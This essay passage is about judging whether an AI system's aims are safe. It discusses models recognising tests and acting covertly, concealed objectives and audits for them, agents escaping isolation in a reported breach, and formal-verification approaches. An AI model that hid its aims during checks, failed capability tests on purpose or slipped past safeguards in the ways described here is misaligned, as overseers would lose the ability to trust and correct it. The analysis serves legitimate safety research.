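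Yudkowsky makes a similar argument in item 31 of his list on MIRI's website. A system that understands its strategic position can choose its outputs to deceive the people who inspect them, including about how intelligent it is and whether it has that understanding. So, he writes, "you can't rely on behavioral inspection" for facts the system might have reason to hide. The argument is sound for a system that has both this ability and a reason to deceive. It does not show that any particular system has them, and an assessor who treats good behaviour as a sign of cunning could never recognise an honest system.

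### Models that recognise tests

Current models have at least some ability to recognise when they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported on covert behaviour by models, such as breaking a rule and hiding it. During an experimental OpenAI training run, the share of cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. The true rate of recognition may be higher, because a model can respond to signs of a test without writing about them.

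Apollo Research and OpenAI found that the idea of being tested, when it appeared in a model's reasoning, made the model act covertly less often. The study's main result was that a new kind of training reduced covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent of test cases, but some of that improvement may have come from the model recognising tests more often. The models in the study are now more than a year old, and newer ones are probably better at noticing signs of a test.

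### Whether concealers are too complicated

People reject grue emeralds because "green" is the simpler hypothesis, and the same reasoning might apply to AI systems. A concealer seems to need everything an honest system needs, plus a rule for recognising when people are checking. If each additional binary digit in a hypothesis halved its probability, a rule 20 digits long would make the concealer about a million times less likely than the honest system. This is a good argument against rival hypotheses that, like grue, include an arbitrary date.

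A clean record is less convincing evidence of good aims when the system can plan. Such a system wouldn't need a special rule for behaving well during checks, because it could work out that doing so would help it achieve a goal the hospital opposes. That harmful goal might explain the record as simply as a good one would. To judge which is more likely, the assessor would need to know which goals training tends to produce, and nobody can yet predict that reliably.

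Santos-Grueiro answers the appeal to simplicity by pointing to the Llama model, which learned its two policies from a few examples and ordinary training methods. Ordinary training can therefore teach a model such a switch when the examples require it. The supplier's examples presumably don't require one, so simplicity may still be some evidence in the hospital's case.

### How often concealment would slip

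A system that conceals its aims also has to keep recognising checks. If it overlooks one check in 100 and does harm whenever it thinks nobody is looking, the 3,000 clean updates practically rule it out. But if it uses only one in 100 of these apparent opportunities, it will be caught doing harm about once in 10,000 checked updates. At that rate, the 3,000 clean updates lower the assessor's suspicion only from 10 to 7.6 per cent.

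The hospital can improve these odds by making its checks harder to recognise. For example, it could sometimes tell the system that an update will go straight into use, then review it anyway. A concealer that believed this would have to either give up a real opportunity or risk exposure.

Current AI systems seem to give themselves away fairly often. The models that Apollo Research studied mentioned the tests in reasoning that researchers could read, and the agents in the Hugging Face breach left thousands of messages behind. If AI systems improve gradually, their first attempts to hide an aim should be clumsy enough to give developers a chance to notice. The weakness of this argument is that nobody can count the systems that hide an aim successfully, because they look like honest systems.

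Developers can also remove the warning signs they rely on. Yudkowsky warns in item 27 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" that training a system against a detector of harmful thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces harmful thoughts that are harder to detect. If a developer retrains its system each time somebody catches it misbehaving, later clean records will be weaker evidence of safe aims than earlier ones.

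### Audits for hidden objectives

Two systems may produce identical outputs through different internal calculations. Santos-Grueiro therefore proposes recording a system's internal activity as well as its responses. If an honest system and one that conceals its aims show different internal activity during the same test, an assessor could tell them apart even though their outputs match.

An internal test could help a lot. Suppose it raises an alarm for 80 per cent of concealers and 5 per cent of honest systems. If the assessor starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that the system is a concealer, a test with no alarm lowers it to about 2.3 per cent, much further than 3,000 clean updates would. An alarm raises it to 64 per cent.

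Researchers need known concealers to check whether a test catches 80 per cent of them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an experiment in which Samuel Marks and colleagues made one in 2025. One group trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model, a second model that scores answers during training. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who didn't know the objective, then investigated the model by questioning it, studying its internal activity and searching its training data.

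Several teams found the hidden objective, which is real evidence that an audit can discover an aim a model has learned to conceal. But success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. One failed team is a small sample, but the hospital would be in a similar position because it normally sees only the supplier's updates. It could reasonably ask the supplier to let independent auditors examine the training data.

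This was one model with one objective, so the results may not apply to others. *AuditBench* (2026) compares auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours. Even a large collection of such models is limited because researchers planted the behaviours. An aim that developed by accident during training might look different inside the network or leave no obvious trace in the training data.

Arvan rejects internal evidence too. He argues that researchers can observe a network's activity in only a tiny fraction of the situations it might face, so infinitely many interpretations fit that activity, just as infinitely many fit its outputs. This shows that internal evidence can't give certainty, but inconclusive evidence can still change probabilities, as in the alarm example. Yudkowsky raises a more practical objection in item 17, that developers have no general method for giving a system a particular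 inner property or verifying that the property is there. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that present tools can provide strong guarantees either.

### Limiting harm without knowing the aims

An engineer can also try to make safety depend less on what the system's aims are. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* discusses two ways of arguing that the risk from a system with bad aims is acceptably low. One is that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried (an inability argument), and the other is that safeguards would stop it (a control argument). Arvan similarly thinks that societies will have to deal with AI systems as they deal with people, through policing and incentives that discourage bad behaviour.

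Neither argument requires the hospital to know the system's aims, but both require other kinds of evidence. If the supplier claims that its system can't plant a subtle flaw, a poor score on a test of that skill is weak support, because a system concealing its aims could fail on purpose. A restriction outside the system is better evidence. If the pharmacy's drug pumps have no network connection and accept new settings only from a nurse at the bedside, the system cannot change those settings directly. It could still display a wrong dose for the nurse to enter.

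## Which safety properties can be checked on outputs

The supplier could stop defending its AI system and instead give the hospital a list of written properties, promising that every update will satisfy all of them. Whether such a list could amount to safety depends on what a checker must observe to find a violation. A checker needs only one output to find a violation of some properties, but cannot find violations of others from any number of outputs.

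### Safety and liveness

In 1985, the computer scientists Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider precisely defined two kinds of property that a run of a program can have. A run is the sequence of states the program passes through. It may have no end, since some programs, such as a hospital's database, are meant to keep running.

- A *safety property* means that nothing bad ever happens. Every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can put right.
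- A *liveness property* means that something good eventually happens. Every finite beginning can still continue in a way that satisfies it.

"The pump never delivers more than 5 millilitres an hour" is a safety property. If the pump exceeds the limit on Tuesday, the log for that day is enough to prove it. "Every alarm eventually reaches a nurse" is a liveness property. No finite log can prove that it was violated, because an alarm that hasn't arrived after ten hours could arrive later. A mathematical proof about the program can still establish that a liveness property holds.

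Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of single runs combines a safety property with a liveness property. For any property P, call a finite beginning of a run doomed if no continuation of it satisfies P. The safety part is "no beginning of this run is doomed", and the liveness part is "this run satisfies P or has a doomed beginning". A run that meets both must satisfy P. The second part is a liveness property because every beginning can continue to a run that meets it. If the beginning is not doomed, some continuation satisfies P, and if it is doomed, any continuation will do. For example, "each order leads to exactly one delivery" splits into "no order is delivered twice" and "every order is eventually delivered". A log can show a violation of the first part but not of the second.

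"Safety" has a much narrower meaning here than in ordinary use. A pump that is switched off never exceeds its limit, but the patient may die for lack of the drug. Engineers usually turn a liveness property into a safety property by adding a deadline. "Every alarm reaches a nurse within 30 seconds" is a safety property because a log can show a violation 30 seconds after the alarm.

### A leak that one run cannot show

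In 2008, Michael Clarkson and Schneider extended the theory to *hyperproperties*. Here, the term means properties of a whole set of runs that depend on how the runs compare with one another, so they cannot be determined from any single run.

Suppose a hospital's website displays the waiting time at the pharmacy. The program that calculates it can also read a confidential record of whether a well-known politician is collecting HIV medication that day. With six people in the queue and "yes" in the record, the website displays 12 minutes. Nothing about that run is suspicious. But with six people in the queue and "no" in the record, the website would display 11 minutes, so anyone who can count the queue can work out from the displayed time whether the politician is collecting the medication.

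A checker who sees only one run cannot find this leak, however closely they study it. A program that always displayed 12 minutes would leak nothing, and it would produce exactly the same output in the first case. A program that always displayed 11 minutes would be just as innocent and would match the second. Only a program that produces both runs is guilty. Written out, with f as the program, q as the queue and s and s′ as any two versions of the secret, the requirement is

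f(q, s) = f(q, s′)

for every q, s and s′. Two runs that differ only in the secret are enough to prove a leak. If the program makes random choices, the checker has to compare how often each output occurs, which takes many runs of each kind.

Proving that there is no leak is harder, because the equation has to hold for every pair. With 1,000 possible queues and a yes-or-no record, a computer can try all 1,000 pairs. If the secret is a note of 100 letters, there are about 3 × 10^141 possible notes, which is too many to try. Engineers can instead join two copies of the program into one larger program, give both copies the same queue and different secrets, and prove that the two displays never differ. This is an ordinary safety property of the larger program, so existing verification tools can work on it. The proof covers only what the engineers counted as output, so the program could still leak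 the record if, for example, the page loads more slowly when the record is "yes".

### What a checker has to observe

The same reasoning applies to the other properties that the hospital might want:

| Property | What the checker must observe |
|---|---|
| A proof is correct | One output |
| The update changes nothing outside the listed files | The execution trace and the environment |
| The update leaks no secret | Several runs that differ only in the secret |
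| Failures are rare | A sample of real use |
| The system behaves the same when nobody is watching | The policy itself |
| The update does no harm in the world | The output and a model of the world |

The requirement about listed files is a frame condition, and the finished code alone doesn't show what else the author's process touched. A low failure rate is also a hyperproperty, because any single failure is compatible with a rate of one in a billion.

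Checking whether a system behaves the same when unobserved is like the leak example, with "someone is watching" as the secret. A tester would have to compare a watched run with an unwatched one, but can see only the watched one. Disguising the tests solves this only if the testers know every sign that the system might use to recognise a test. Otherwise they need the policy itself, which for a neural network consists of the weights and the software that runs them. Nobody can yet work out a large model's policy from these.

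Whether an output is harmful depends on facts that the output doesn't contain. For example, the same dose of a drug can cure one patient and kill another. Yudkowsky relies on this point in items 28 to 30 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", where he argues that people cannot determine a powerful plan's consequences by inspecting it. Some researchers think mathematics could be used to determine those consequences instead.

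### Provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that people could control an AI system far more intelligent than themselves by running only software that comes with a machine-checked proof of safety. No system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem, and proofs are easy to check. They mention that a complete checker for one formal system takes only 300 lines of code. People would not need to trust or understand the AI system that found the proof.

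Their plan is based on proof-carrying code, which George Necula developed in the 1990s. A program arrives together with a proof that running it will satisfy a specification, and the computer checks the proof first. Producing such a program takes four steps:

1. Discover the algorithm and the knowledge it needs.
2. Write the specification.
3. Write code to meet the specification.
4. Prove that the code meets it.

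AI systems would do most of the work, but people would control the specification and use AI to help make sure it omits nothing. Special hardware would run only code that had a valid proof. A machine that makes DNA would not operate without a proof that the DNA was safe, and a drone would not take off without a safety proof. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the finished programs will not be neural networks. A network would discover how to do a task, and researchers or other AI systems would extract the method and rewrite it as ordinary code.

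They also argue that nothing weaker than a proof is enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation that the axioms allow. Computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, they reason, there must be some way to violate it, and a hostile AI system might find it. This is correct for a machine that the axioms describe completely. But the proof may be far too long for anyone to find or store. A device with only 64 bytes of memory has 2^512 possible states, about 10^154, which is too many to check one by one, and a shorter proof may not exist. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't show that a violation exists. The argument also covers only the machine, not the DNA's effect in a human body.

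### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, account for the body and everything else outside the machine by adding a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. In their framework, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system satisfies the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't. They point out that without a world model, a verifier can relate inputs only to outputs, not to outcomes.

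A simple drug model shows what such a guarantee looks like. Suppose that 80 per cent of a drug in the blood remains after an hour, that the pump then adds at most 4 milligrams per litre, and that levels above 20 are toxic. The specification is that the level never exceeds 20. If it is at most 20 now, an hour later it will be at most

0.8 × 20 + 4 = 20

and the same step applies to every later hour. If the patient starts at or below 20, the level will stay there for ever, whatever the AI system chooses within its limit. The verifier needs no information about how the system chooses.

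Now suppose the patient's kidneys are failing and 90 per cent of the drug remains after each hour. At the maximum dose, the level climbs towards 40, twice the toxic level. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply to this patient because it relies on the drug clearing faster.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend building uncertainty of this kind into the model. Where people are too complicated to predict, for instance, the model can list a range of things they might do, and the verifier must check them all. A more cautious model makes the guarantee safer but the system less useful. For example, a model that allows for up to 95 per cent of the drug remaining would limit the pump to 1 milligram per litre an hour. That protects the patient with failing kidneys, but a patient who eliminates the drug normally would never get above 5 milligrams per litre, which may be too little to work.

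"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0, where there is no world model, to level 5, where no model is needed because the specification holds in every possible world. A trained simulator that nobody can interpret is at level 1, and a model whose every part human experts have audited is at level 3. Specifications run from level 0 to level 7, which would encode everything that people want in every context. The rule about toxic levels is at about level 3, a hand-written specification of one limited property. Engineers routinely write such rules. "Never give harmful advice" is much harder to specify, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who gets it, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

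An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can take the model's unreliability into account. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

For a 30-day hospital stay in hourly steps, n is 720. An ε of 1 in 10,000 gives about 93 per cent, and an ε of one in a million gives 99.93 per cent. The formula is sound, but someone has to justify the value of ε, and a record of past predictions can do so only within the limits that apply to any clean record. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* proposes one approach to this.

 

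This 2026 position paper proposes that an agent learn its world model while it works and build a simplified version that a verifier can analyse. It cites earlier research in which the simplification's error could be measured, which is the kind of evidence needed to support a value for ε.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a system with a harmful plan has to predict only how that plan will go, and can choose one that is easy to predict, whereas a verifier needs a model that covers every relevant effect of whatever the system might do. Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so others can challenge them.

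### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple designed around this idea. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in the physical world behind a "gatekeeper" that let through only verified actions. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were working on mathematical guarantees for areas such as infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing. One of the Oxford projects concerned a power grid with millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries.

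The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning because commercial models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the necessary abilities. Nora Ammann later took over as director. Her revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the £18 million meant for machine learning into tools for writing and checking proofs. She adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* also announced that existing projects on physical systems would run to completion but the planned second phase would not go ahead.

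The programme now focuses on cybersecurity. ARIA is funding eight projects to test whether AI can make formally verified defences practical on a large scale. In its call for proposals, ARIA also invites more teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and says a separate team will then attack that software. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team and a deadline of 31 October 2026 for the next batch. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

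ARIA said it made the change because of the speed of AI progress, so the change is not evidence that world models don't work. But it means fewer tests of guarantees about the physical world. Cybersecurity is an easier case, because much of what the specification describes happens inside computers. Ammann points to an earlier American programme in which verified software, including an operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, among them a helicopter. She also expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to audit.

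### Dickson, Hatfield-Dodds and Omohundro

In 2024, Andrew Dickson argued that strong guarantees about AI systems in the physical world will not be possible in the near future. He wrote that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that no drone or DNA machine today comes with a proof that it cannot do harm, although such proofs would be worth a lot of money. In his example, engineers formally checked software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but this did not cover a faulty transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to 40 per cent.

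Dickson also considered what it would take to prove that a strand of DNA is harmless. In 2022, a leading simulation of one very simple cell covered 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. A model of the body would also need a starting point, and a map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 million gigabytes.

These figures rule out exact simulation, but a guarantee may not require it. The drug example used one number for the whole body. A DNA machine could similarly be limited to a list of sequences that biologists already consider harmless. The proof would then show only that the machine keeps to the list, and confidence in the list would come from ordinary biology. But the machine could not make anything new, which is what many of its users want it for.

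Another of Dickson's objections, which is harder to avoid, is that even a correct proof about a machine doesn't show that the machine in the room is the one in the proof, with the same wiring and no hidden additions. A customer who uses an AI system over the internet can't even inspect the machine. Ammann's plan for the ARIA programme lists this among its open problems.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) builds verification tools and maintains Hypothesis, a program that searches for inputs on which other software fails. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that even a small model with a few billion weights is far too large for formal tools to verify usefully. Treating the weights as exact real numbers would simplify the problem but make the conclusions irrelevant, because computers round. In the usual floating-point format, adding 1 to 10^16 and then subtracting 10^16 gives 0 instead of 1.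 This objection is strong against plans to verify a network directly, but weaker against Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to replace the network with ordinary code, or against a verifier that checks only the network's outputs.

Hatfield-Dodds thinks world models only move the problem, since someone must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. He supports using AI to write verified software, but expects machine learning to remain better at some tasks, so the risks of those systems would remain. He also doesn't think people will keep AI systems as mere tools, because a user can repeatedly ask a tool for the best next action and carry out its answer.

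In reply, Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but not with the conclusion. He argued that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify, so they don't have to verify whatever system they are given. He also argued that known physics covers everything in ordinary experience and that each branch of engineering has its own reliable models. He cited experts who expected that by 2026 AI systems would prove theorems as well as someone with a PhD. That forecast has held up well, to judge by the Lean proofs in OpenAI's recent mathematics releases. His point about physics is less convincing. Another participant answered that nobody could use the basic laws alone to predict in detail how water freezes under pressure.

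Under questioning, Omohundro described a narrower aim of protecting software, codes and hardware from attack by AI systems, and having trusted checkers approve designs that untrusted systems propose. A critic in the same discussion explained why this is much more feasible than proving that a program is harmless to others. An engineer can prove that a database resists a certain class of attacks by reasoning about that database alone. To prove that a program will never crash another database with an innocent-looking series of requests, the engineer would need to know the faults of every database the program might contact.

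### Rice's theorem

People sometimes object that a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 makes programs of this kind impossible. The theorem covers any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. Rice proved that no single method can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has such a property.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no method can decide, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Suppose someone had a perfect checker that could decide whether any program will ever output a dose of 1,000 millilitres. Given any program Q, they could write a new program that runs Q, ignores its result and then outputs 1,000 millilitres. The new program outputs that dose exactly when Q finishes, so running the checker on it would show whether Q finishes. This would contradict Turing's result, so no such checker can exist.

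The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but a checker can still verify particular programs. For example, a program whose only instruction is "output 5" never outputs 1,000. The theorem also allows a checker that is never wrong but sometimes answers "not proved". The hospital would then reject updates that got this answer, including some safe ones, and the supplier would have to rewrite them in a form the checker could handle. Proof-carrying code works this way, since the author has to supply a proof and the checker only has to check it.

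The theorem also does not apply directly to a neural network that produces an answer of limited length, because its calculation always finishes. In principle, someone could try every input. Verifying a network is hard because it has too many inputs and weights, and better methods can make progress on that problem.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) makes the stronger claim that even if someone built a safe AI system, nobody could prove it safe. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that such a proof is feasible and adds that a revision of physics might make it irrelevant. Rice's theorem doesn't support a claim that strong, and Goertzel expressed a doubt without proving it.

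### An oracle that only proves theorems

Yudkowsky considers an extreme case, a system whose outputs are so restricted that checking them might be enough. In his dialogue, Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways it could do harm, such as manipulating the people who read its answers or sending a signal through how long it takes to reply. Alice finally suggests an AI that can only try to prove theorems that people have chosen in advance. A verifier checks each proof and returns 1 if it is valid and 0 if it is not, and thermite then destroys the verifier. No person ever sees the proof. Bob agrees that this might be safe.

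The AI cannot make the verifier output 1 for a statement that has no proof if the verifier has no faults and the axioms are consistent. It can still make the verifier output 0 for a provable statement by withholding the proof. This choice can therefore carry at most one bit per theorem, if the verifier always replies after the same fixed time. The physical isolation also has to work, and no proof about theorems can guarantee that.

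Bob objects that the system is now useless. It could advance some areas of mathematics by decades, he says, but MIRI's researchers hardly ever know exactly which theorem they need. He estimates that such an oracle would have advanced their own field by a week or perhaps a month. The AI would be more useful if it could also suggest theorems, but it would then have a wide choice of outputs again, which would give it a chance to slip in something harmful.

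A participant in a later discussion replied that the same arrangement could answer many more questions. For any NP problem, people can extract a full answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. To find the smallest factor of 8,051, they could first ask whether it has a factor between 2 and 45, and then halve the range each time, reaching 83 after about seven questions. The AI has no choice of answer, because only one number is the smallest factor. If a problem has many valid answers, people can ask for the shortest, with ties broken alphabetically.

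The AI can support a "yes" by submitting the factor, but for many problems nobody knows a short proof of a "no". *Interactive proofs* can let a verifier check a "no" by asking a series of questions that depend on random numbers, as in the test that Blum and Kannan describe for networks with different shapes. In 1990, Adi Shamir completed a proof that a fast verifier can use this method to check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take an extremely long time.

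One such method can confirm that a problem has no solution. Write a possible solution as n binary digits, and construct a formula g that equals 1 for each solution and 0 for everything else. The AI claims that the sum of g over all 2^n possibilities is zero. The check then proceeds as follows, with all arithmetic done as remainders after division by a prime number p larger than 2^n:

1. The AI sends a formula in one variable, which it claims is the sum over all the digits except the first.
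2. The verifier puts 0 and then 1 into this formula and checks that the two results add up to the claimed total.
3. The verifier picks a random number r, fixes the first digit at r, and takes the formula's value at r as the new claimed total.
4. They repeat this for each remaining digit, and at the end the verifier calculates g itself for the random numbers it has chosen.

If the original total is false, the AI has to send a false formula to pass the second step. Two different formulas whose highest power is d can agree at no more than d values, so the random r reveals the difference unless it is one of those values. The chance that a false claim passes every round is at most n × d/p. With n = 100 and d = 300, that is about 2 in 10^26.

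The verifier does little work, but an AI that followed the method directly would have to add up 2^100 terms. The participant who made the proposal did not know how much extra effort such proofs would take. They also worried that an AI might refuse certain questions to steer people towards others, and considered this a possibly fatal flaw. For these problems, either "yes" or "no" can always be proved, so people would notice a refusal, but they could not tell whether the AI was unwilling or unable to answer.

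A human still has to write each question in mathematical form, and the answer won't cover anything the question leaves out. But Bob's verdict is too harsh for more modest purposes. The hospital knows one theorem it wants proved, which is that its dosing routine never exceeds the limit. An oracle of this kind could prove this and many similar facts about software that people already depend on.

### Assuring the whole system

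Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, think engineers should start with the "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI", and justify confidence in the whole system that contains the AI component. As in their earlier work, Bloomfield and Rushby treat a neural network as untrusted and want something else to check or block its outputs while it runs.

How well this works depends on how much of the system is conventional. A self-driving car contains a lot of ordinary engineering around its neural networks. Engineers can list and quantify the hazards of a system built for one purpose, such as planning deliveries, and then work out how reliable each safeguard must be. If a system is little more than a language model, the checker will often have to be another AI system, which must differ from the first and be shown to be more reliable.

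The hardest case is a general agent that can do almost anything a person does at a computer. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that correctness is hard to specify and check for such an agent. This is a large concession, because many companies now want to use these agents. Bloomfield and Rushby also think superhuman AI is a remote prospect and want people to focus on systems a little more capable than those of 2025. Others strongly disagree, but the case for external safeguards doesn't depend on how close superhuman AI is.

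The Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents got out of their isolated computers, is a warning that external safeguards have limits. Bloomfield and Rushby would answer that a system should never depend on a single barrier. But barriers don't fail independently when an agent is looking for a way through them, so engineers have to design each one to withstand an opponent as well as accidents.

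At the hospital, engineers could put the small dose-limiting program between the AI system's software and the pumps and prove that it blocks every dose above the limit. But a program that can only block actions can enforce only safety properties in Alpern and Schneider's sense, so it would not help a patient whose dose never came. To handle missed doses, the hospital would need a separate alarm that sounds when a scheduled dose is ten minutes late, and a nurse who can give the drug by hand.
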